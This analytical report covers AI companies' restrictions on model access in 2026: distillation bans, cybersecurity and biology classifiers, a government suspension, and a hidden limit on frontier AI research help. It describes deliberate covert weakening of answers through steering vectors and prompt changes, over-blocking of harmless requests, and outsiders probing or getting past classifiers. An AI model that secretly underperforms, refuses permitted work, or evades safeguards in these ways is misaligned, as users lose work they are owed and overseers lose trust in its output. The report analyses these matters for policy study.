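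Osmani's explanation covered only games. Other users said Claude had refused harmless reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to work out how it functions. Constantin also mentions developers whose anti-cheat code and security reviews triggered separate safeguards against hacking. These problems may have coincided by chance, but a developer whose work had stopped could easily see them as one sweeping ban.

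Anthropic doesn't sell games, so people complained mostly that the rule was too broad, not that it protected the company from competitors. Anthropic did have its own interest in the rule, since game publishers might otherwise have sued it.

### Helping a rival, or shutting out a customer

The case for competing-product bans begins with a company's ordinary freedom to choose whom it sells to and on what terms. A company that has spent billions on a model has little reason to help a competitor replace it, and would have less reason to invest in the next model if any customer could copy this one. Most customers lose nothing because they have no plans to build a rival.

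The safety argument supports a narrower ban. A developer can train its model to refuse help with a bioweapon, but it can't control a copy that someone else trains on the model's answers. The copier can leave out the refusals, and if they release the copy's weights, nobody can withdraw them. This is a serious reason to stop laboratories that neglect safeguards from distilling the most capable models, but it doesn't justify cutting off an American coding app that adds a better interface to Claude and doesn't train models.

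Critics reply that AI companies are forbidding others to do what they did themselves, since they trained their models on books and websites mostly without asking the people who wrote them. In September 2025, the same month it barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic* over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows others to distil it.

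Companies can answer that the Chinese laboratories used false accounts and broke terms they had accepted, whereas a judge in *Bartz* found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. But this defence rests on contracts, and the writers whose books were used never had the chance to set terms. Someone who accepts training on other people's work should find distillation by a paying customer fairly mild, while critics of such training have a complaint against both the companies and the laboratories.

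A more practical objection from customers is that their supplier has started to compete with them. Brookings says that companies like Anthropic want to be "both trusted business partners and deadly commercial rivals". Cursor, one of Anthropic's best customers, built its coding tool largely on Claude. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and a year later Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal market shares, totaling more than 70 percent. When Anthropic also moved into legal and financial work, the stock prices of the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell.

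### What competition law reaches

American competition law gives these customers little protection, since section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply when a company acting alone cuts them off. Brookings adds that, under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist doesn't necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with a competitor. Anthropic doesn't appear to be a monopolist, since it had 40 percent of the business market for AI models at the end of 2025, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google.

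Brookings supports the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's proposed rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. The rule would still let Anthropic close fraudulent accounts, but rivalry alone would not justify cutting off one coding app while serving a similar one. It would require a new law, which Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to pass.

For now, customers are protected mainly by their ability to switch providers. Brookings doubts that a refusal to deal would work while several companies sell models of similar quality and start-ups can turn to cheap Chinese ones. This protection could weaken, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to exclude some competitors and are all moving into business applications. If Washington also restricted Chinese models to counter distillation, as the 200 start-ups feared, developers would lose another alternative,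 and the measure would help American AI companies against their own American customers.

Anthropic has also called for "rapid, coordinated action among industry players" and shares technical signs of distillation with other labs. Sharing only warnings about fraudulent accounts is easy to defend under section 1 of the Sherman Act, unlike agreeing on which competitors to refuse to serve.

### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

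An openly commercial rule might cause less resentment than one presented as a safety measure, because nobody can expose a motive the company has already admitted. The cases offer some support for this. China's ministry used the word "pretext", and a Chinese researcher whom Chen and Li quote accused Washington of habitually confusing commercial competition with national security. Neither accusation would make much sense against a company that had said it didn't want to help its rivals.

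But explaining the commercial rule frankly didn't make it popular. Anthropic has also told customers that it expects them not to use its services to undermine Anthropic's own products. Programmers ridiculed this explanation online, and some thought the ban impossible to enforce. These few forum comments show only that a frank explanation can annoy people too. Brookings objects to the power that the clauses give a supplier, however honestly the supplier explains them.

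The reason a company gives for the rule seems to affect what people complain about more clearly than how much they resent the rule. They call it unfair or hypocritical when the reason is commercial and dishonest when the reason is security. These cases don't show which reason damages legitimacy more, because they also differ in who lost access and how much that harmed them. China's government would probably have objected to the accusations whatever reason came with them. Researchers could test this better with a survey experiment that shows developers the same clause, gives half of them a commercial reason and half a security reason, and asks whether the company has the right to impose it.

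## Blocks on cybersecurity and biology requests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell publicly. Two months later it released a successor to the public, with safety classifiers that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Unlike bans on competing products, which mainly affect rivals, these blocks affected customers with no plans to compete, such as programmers, security staff and people with a question about a blood test. Critics also had a different suspicion, that Anthropic was exaggerating a danger to advertise its product.

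### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Whoever finds such a flaw first can report it for repair or use it in an attack, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

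Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

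This is ambiguous as a costly signal. Anthropic gave up whatever the public would have paid for its best model, but the credits presumably cost it less than their face value, and the announcement brought it a lot of attention. The choice of partners also affected competition, because launch partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a small rival that Anthropic hadn't selected could not buy the same tool. Anthropic picked the partners itself, although it suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better place for such work.

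### Marketing or a real jump in ability

Some experts did not believe the warnings. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The expert accepted some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't test the model or tell how much humans had helped it. Sceptics later had a stronger argument, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The research organisation Epoch AI set out to check this argument in June.

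The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had run the same kinds of test on other models since 2023, had early access to Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking it over completely in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. That gap partly closed within months, when a newer version of Mythos became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations,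 according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Epoch AI's answer to the sceptics differs by skill. It found a large and real jump in the model's ability to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. This put the model about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. Epoch AI could not tell how much the model had added to finding flaws. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more on looking for them.

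So Anthropic was right about at least half of what it claimed, and the institute and Epoch AI had no product to sell. Their findings don't reveal Anthropic's motives, since a company can publicise a real danger to help its business. Some people who had helped spread the alarm also had second thoughts. Wiblin had made a video about the model for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Responding to criticism of it in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on whether they had been.

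### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to Glasswing's members. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered any request to Fable 5 that a classifier flagged. Anthropic said it would tell users every time this happened.

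A visible fallback is easier to accept than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer and knows why it may be a worse one. (A separate limit on AI research, which Anthropic at first hid from users, caused much of the anger that week.)

Anthropic made the blocks too broad on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that someone who tricks the classifier slightly will usually get something from the margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

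Anthropic admitted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, and dangerous biology often looks like medicine. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the makers of the blood-pressure drug captopril began with the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

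This is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule. It also means that Anthropic's launch date was one reason the blocks were so broad, and that a later launch could have spared users the worst of them.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 49,995 harmless ones, so about 1 block in 527 is correct.

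In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of blocks that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Catching every malicious request would improve it only from 1 in 527 to 1 in 501, while cutting false positives by 85 percent would improve it to about 1 in 80.

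These numbers are illustrative, and the real false positive rate was probably lower. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions included a fallback, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were randomly distributed, a fallback in 5 percent of sessions would mean that about 1 request in 390 was blocked. With the same 100 malicious requests, about 1 block in 28 would be correct.

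However, the blocks were concentrated in certain fields. A biologist would have seen them all day, while a lawyer might have used Fable 5 for a month without seeing one. An average of 5 percent could mean that most customers noticed nothing and a few found the model nearly useless.

The blocks can be justified even if most of them are mistakes. If one of the 95 correct blocks prevents an epidemic, that outweighs irritating 49,995 users. But almost everyone the classifier blocks is innocent and knows it, and they never see any attack it stops. Their experience will therefore nearly always count against the rule, even if the rule is good.

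### What users noticed

The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a fallback. By the following day, the question got a normal answer. The writer judged in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke, and quotes one user saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Constantin also mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. That is a bigger nuisance than one weak answer, because people were giving Fable 5 jobs that ran for hours.

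Working scientists had perhaps the best grounds for complaint. Anthropic had promoted the launch with biology results from Mythos 5. Its own protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug development about tenfold, and its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of older models about 80 percent of the time. But a biologist who read about these results and bought access to Fable 5 got Opus 4.8 for most questions about their work. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, in pharmaphorum, reported a backlash over the rerouted questions, though it came from AI researchers. Biologists may have complained less in public, or kept using other models.

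### Thirty days of customer data

In the example above, 5 of the 100 malicious requests get through. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting past the classifier, 14 attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that judges requests one at a time doesn't take earlier failures into account.

This was a large part of Anthropic's case for a second restriction. The company began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. But some business customers had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. A hospital, for instance, may have promised its patients that no supplier would hold copies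 of their records.

Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. Anthropic said in June that its retention policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The policy was better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the blocks were, because it annoyed the company's largest customers and earned it little publicity.

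Anthropic partly backed down on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. Automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. More than 100 customers helped design the system, as did Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure cloud business, which all sell Claude to companies that care about where their data goes.

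The system was not ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 without retention in the meantime. That makes it harder to argue that retention was necessary, although a bank with a long-standing contract is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous new account. The concession also went to businesses that could take large contracts elsewhere, while individual subscribers got nothing comparable.

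### The government's order

Three days after the launch, the US government cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. A formal letter arrived that evening, and users had lost access by about ten o'clock.

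The Commerce Department's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that it covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips for China, but Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military use.

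Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found very little. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in a piece of software, and in one case it wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) links to an earlier story about security experts who also sided with Anthropic and urged the government to lift the ban.

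Anthropic arguably invited the order with its own warnings. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic itself had publicised that bar in April, when it said the fallout from such abilities could be severe. Officials who believed this had some reason to treat any way around the safeguards as an emergency. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have paused access.

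But Anthropic had warned about the model without its safeguards, and had said at launch that nobody could make those safeguards perfect. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. If candid warnings lead to an order like this one, other companies will give fewer of them.

Anthropic argued in its defence against the government that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where the work is routine and other companies' models do it freely. If so, blocking that work had prevented little harm, and Anthropic was in effect conceding this to its users. The margin may still be useful as a buffer against more serious attempts to get around the block, but a programmer who runs into it loses help with routine work for a benefit that is hard to see.

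In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Users were judging Anthropic's classifiers by nearly the same standards.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Government researchers had tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users, none of whom had taken part in it.

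Many users decided that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside testing firm found within a day that the model was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the extra blocks and promised to notify users of them, but it hadn't said how much they would lower the quality of the work.

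### Narrower blocks and verified access

Anthropic loosened the restrictions several times over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What it still restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks per session in Claude Code; users may look for flaws in source code | Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws |
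| 6 October | Three levels of verified access for security professionals | Each level requires an application |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, at a lower price; security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 | Strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for everyone else |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should allow, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork mostly went through afterwards, but professional research did not, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for it. The 85 percent figure is Anthropic's own, and the company later described it slightly differently, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

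The September change fits the outside evidence well. Epoch AI had found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits and an uncertain one in the ability to find flaws, and Anthropic now allowed flaw-finding while still blocking exploit-writing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also gives an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. The two are the same model, so the difference comes from the safeguards. As paddo pointed out, the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Publishing both scores gave Anthropic's critics a number to quote, but that is better than leaving users to work out the difference themselves.

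A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, and retraining can't teach a classifier to tell them apart when it has only the text. Verified access addresses this by adding evidence that might distinguish them, such as an employer's letter and a client's permission. In October Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to more security teams and moved Glasswing's members into one of the programme's three levels. A similar programme covers the life sciences. The researchers in Klyman's survey who risked losing their accounts for testing models had asked for something like this.

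Requiring users to prove what they do before they get access can be unfair, because established organisations can do this more easily than students, hobbyists or freelance security researchers. The US government also has a say in who gets access. Anthropic developed its life sciences programme in partnership with the government and at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so a scientist in Nairobi could not qualify, however good their reason for studying viruses.

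By November, anyone could use Fable 5.2, and organisations with a beneficial use in security or biomedicine could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens (word fragments the model reads), down from $10. Mythos still came with 30 days of data retention by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already had a no-retention agreement could keep it until the new storage system was ready.

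OpenAI appears to divide its models in a similar way. Anthropic's November comparison of models includes a separate OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber. If the two leading competitors both divide their customers this way, a blocked user can't easily get around the rule by switching to the other company. That would make the restriction more likely to prevent harm and weaken the suspicion that one company invented the danger for publicity.

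### Accepting the danger and disputing the breadth

Several independent writers accepted the restrictions in principle. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing, which restricted Anthropic's Claude Mythos to security researchers, "sounds necessary to me". In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought the model was roughly in line with the longer trend but agreed that its hacking ability had become frightening enough to make Glasswing necessary. Understanding AI's writer found Anthropic's caution with Fable 5 understandable, even after getting a fallback on a question about protein.

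None of the people who accepted the rule had a say in it, so their acceptance depended on what they expected it to achieve. They believed that the danger was real and that limiting access would help. The people who rejected the restriction outright, such as LeCun and the expert whom Marcus quoted, mostly doubted that the danger was real. Hardly anyone seems to have argued that the danger was real but that Anthropic should have sold the model without limits anyway.

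Moussouris came closest to objecting in principle. She told Axios that all AI models need to help defenders find flaws, or defence can't keep up with attack. She was criticising the government, but her argument applies equally to Anthropic's blocks on the same work. Anthropic lifted its block on finding flaws in source code less than three months later.

These are the opinions of a few prominent people, most of whom write about AI for a living. The actions of paying customers are more informative, though the evidence covers only businesses. Over 100 businesses objected to the terms strongly enough to spend time helping Anthropic design better ones, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the whole restriction was a pretext.

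## Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one more restriction. If someone asked for help building a leading AI model, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction within two days and apologised, but it kept the restriction in place.

Anthropic justified the rule as a safety measure, but the people most likely to run into it were its potential competitors. The episode was therefore a more direct test of the suspicion that safety was a pretext than the blocks on cybersecurity and biology had been.

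### What Anthropic announced on page 13

Anthropic did disclose the rule in Fable 5's system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model. The card ran to 319 pages, though, and Understanding AI noted that the passage was on page 13. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) and Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quote the original.

The rule covered "frontier LLM development", which means building the most capable large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (software that prepares huge amounts of text and feeds it to a new model), distributed training infrastructure (which splits training among thousands of chips), and chip design. It said the rule would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

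A question about hacking or viruses visibly switched the user to Opus 4.8. Under the limit on AI research, Fable 5 would instead keep answering, and Anthropic listed several ways it could make those answers worse.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. Software might, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general before it passes on a question about training. A steering vector changes the model's calculations instead. While a model works, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Engineers can compare these lists for two kinds of text, such as expert answers and vague ones, and treat the average difference as a direction. If *h* is the model's current list and *v* is that direction, the software replaces *h* with

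*h* + *kv*,

where *k* sets how strongly it pushes the model that way. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, engineers train a small set of extra weights, which the company could switch on for flagged requests while the main model stays as it is. Anthropic did not specify which methods Fable 5 used or how much worse its answers would be.

Anthropic estimated that the rule would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. That could still be a heavy burden for a few customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and each sent as many requests as the average customer, 30 percent of their requests would get a weakened answer. If each sent ten times as many requests as the average customer, the share would be 3 percent.

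Before the launch, Anthropic interviewed its own model, Mythos 5, about the plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the limit made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning and show signs of apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase those signs. Mythos 5 also raised concerns in the interviews, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Anthropic's later apology does not suggest that it had asked outside AI researchers for their views.

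### The outcry and the apology

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers, who already disliked Anthropic's closed models, and from safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the rule "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage".

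Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. He was exaggerating, since the rule targeted building large language models and not every medical use of AI. But nobody outside Anthropic could check where the boundary lay. Critics also worried that academics who test models couldn't tell whether a low score reflected Fable 5's ability or the restriction.

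Some prominent users cared more about the model than about the rule. Goldman mentions Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who wrote about how far Fable 5 outperformed its competitors. Andrej Karpathy also praised the model and complained only that the safeguards were a little "trigger-happy", though he had joined Anthropic a month earlier.

Anthropic changed course on Wednesday 10 June and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement explaining why it had hidden the limit. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, and Anthropic had wanted to launch quickly with very few false positives. By 11 June it had rewritten the system card to match the new policy.

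### What changed and what stayed

| | At launch | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Building frontier language models | The same |
| What the user gets | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | In Claude's apps, an answer from Opus 4.8; through the API, a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Notice | None | Every time, with a reason on the API |
| Harmless requests caught | Very few, by Anthropic's account | Possibly more, as Anthropic warned |
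| Anthropic's own research | Not restricted | Not restricted |

(The API is the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.)

The limit was still in force in late November, at least for some models. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a refusal. The guide covers Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and several smaller models, but does not specify which reasons apply to which model. It does not mention Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to the newest model.

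Outside the developer guide, the limit has become less prominent. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describe the biology and cybersecurity safeguards but not this one. Anthropic also does not seem to have announced any loosening of the limit comparable to the 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks that Constantin reported in August.

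Developers may also have to pay for refused requests. Anthropic charges for the input when it refuses a request about frontier AI or biology, but not when it refuses one about cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, an engineer who submits 50,000 tokens of training code and gets a refusal still pays 50 cents. If the engineer has set up Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation can also go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

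Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it charges only where it has measured low volumes of false positives. But few people ask how to train a frontier model, so the number of false positives could be low even if a large share of the refusals were wrong. The charge is also a weak deterrent to a rich laboratory, since ten thousand test requests of 500 tokens each would cost $50.

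Anthropic's explanation for the limit shifted as well. On 9 June it wrote mainly about developers with weaker safeguards, then mentioned its ban on competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who added national security two days later. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies had an advantage in chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

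The developer guide gives only the commercial reason. It says a flagged request could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's terms restrict. A June copy of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already had this explanation. Its entries for cybersecurity and biology refer to harm instead. A heading in the revised system card calls the original limit "competitive use safeguards". A company can have several reasons for one rule, but a developer who read only the guide would not know that this rule had anything to do with safety.

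Critics had objected to the secrecy, the exemption for Anthropic's own researchers, and the advantage the company gained over competitors. Notifying users could address only the secrecy.

### The case for slowing other developers

Anthropic's safety argument is that recent models speed up work on the next ones, so a competitor could use Fable 5 to build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and release it with weaker safeguards. If all developers build faster, people also have less time to prepare for new models. Anthropic's contractual ban on building competing models mainly stopped customers who honored their contracts. Anthropic had blamed Chinese laboratories for fraudulent accounts, which gave it reason to want a rule that software could enforce.

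The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote one of the most detailed defences of the limit, thought Anthropic was entitled to impose it whether its motive was safety, competition or a mixture. He also pointed out that nobody had lost anything they used to have, because Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms and Anthropic would not have released the new model to the public without the extra safeguards.

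The safety argument has some gaps. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. In the same document, it judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed after running its own tests. These findings don't contradict the limit, because a model can save a competitor months of work without replacing anyone. But Anthropic seems to have set a higher bar for treating this ability as a major danger in its own hands than for withholding it from others. Mowshowitz noticed the same tension, though he defended the limit.

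The rule also fitted its stated reason loosely. If Anthropic was concerned about developers with poor safeguards, it could have given full service to a laboratory with good ones. Instead, the rule depended on the subject of the request, so it treated a careless company, a careful one and a university group the same. A ban on competition would work this way, but so would a safety rule if the company didn't know who its customers were, which was a problem given the fraudulent accounts.

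Giving verified researchers access would have narrowed the rule to match the reason for it. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers the model without these safeguards, and accepted that this would require checking who they were. By November, Anthropic had similar programmes for security and biomedical organisations. AI researchers would be harder to sort, since some move between universities and competing companies and most publish their methods, but the same difficulty exists in biology, where Anthropic thought the effort worthwhile.

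### Notice and secrecy

Every visible refusal reveals a little about where the line is. Suppose a laboratory asks for a complete pretraining pipeline and gets a fallback, then asks for only the part that removes duplicate text, and Fable 5 answers. After a few hundred attempts, the laboratory's engineers know which pieces and wordings get through and can put the pieces together themselves. To prevent this, the company has to add a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity, and flag more harmless requests. If the company conceals the block, the laboratory gets no such feedback, and the rule can stay narrow.

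Keeping the limit secret does harm of its own, mostly to people the limit never affects. Suppose Fable 5 answers 5 percent of ordinary requests poorly by mistake. A million requests would then produce roughly 50,000 accidental failures and, at Anthropic's rate of 0.03 percent, 300 deliberate ones. A user who gets a poor answer would have about a 1 in 168 chance of having hit the limit, which is hardly worth worrying about.

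Now suppose the software flags a tenth of the requests from an engineer who works on training infrastructure. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 get deliberately weakened answers, and 45 of the other 900 get poor answers through ordinary error. More than two thirds of this engineer's poor answers are therefore deliberate. Neither user can tell from an answer whether it was deliberately weakened, and both may waste time checking good ones.

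Mowshowitz made this argument with different numbers. Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03 percent of requests and 0.1 percent of organisations. He supposed that users might worry about being affected in 3 percent of requests and at 10 or even 50 percent of organisations. He would rather have a visible limit that took effect ten times as often. In a million requests, that would mean 3,000 open fallbacks to a good model instead of 300 hidden ones and 30,000 occasions for doubt. His figures for worry are guesses, but if they are roughly right, secrecy is better only if a doubt harms a user less than about a tenth as much as a fallback does.

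Secrecy probably also worked less well against the large laboratories it targeted than against small users. A large laboratory could send Fable 5 the same 1,000 tasks in two wordings, one obviously about frontier AI and one disguised. If the success rate were 60 percent for one wording and 50 percent for the other, the gap would be more than four times its standard error, too large to be chance. For a graduate student with 20 tasks, the same gap would be smaller than its standard error and could not be distinguished from chance. The laboratories also knew to look for the limit because Anthropic had announced it in its system card.

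*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Lambert worried that a company that accepts this could later let a model quietly manipulate a workplace whose project it considers unsafe, although he made clear that Anthropic had not done this. Anthropic itself had listed undermining other developers' research among the ways its models might cause harm. It meant a model acting on its own initiative, not one whose help Anthropic had deliberately weakened, but a developer whose training code had quietly been made worse would have trouble telling which had happened.

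Mowshowitz agreed that the secrecy was a serious mistake, but he thought some critics were treating a familiar practice as new. He is right that all AI companies train their models to hold back in certain areas, such as sex and violence, often without users being able to see it, and this makes an absolute rule against hidden limits hard to defend. Still, a reader can usually notice that a story is tamer than requested, whereas weakened training code may look like the model's best work. An engineer might spend weeks and a lot of computing power on it before finding out.

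Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Anthropic cited speed, the same reason it gave for the very broad biology blocks. Lambert replied that a company that can't meet its safety targets should postpone the release. Anthropic promised a visible version within the week, which suggests that starting with one would not have delayed the launch by much. However, the visible version made more mistakes. One of Lambert's readers complained that the classifier had flagged a question about why researchers hadn't followed up an obscure paper from 2012.

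The reversal answered the complaint about secrecy fairly well. Lambert wrote afterwards that he could now test Fable 5 in his work and know whether it was restricted. He had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and said he had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over an open limit. In a note added on 11 June to his Interconnects article, he praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore his trust.

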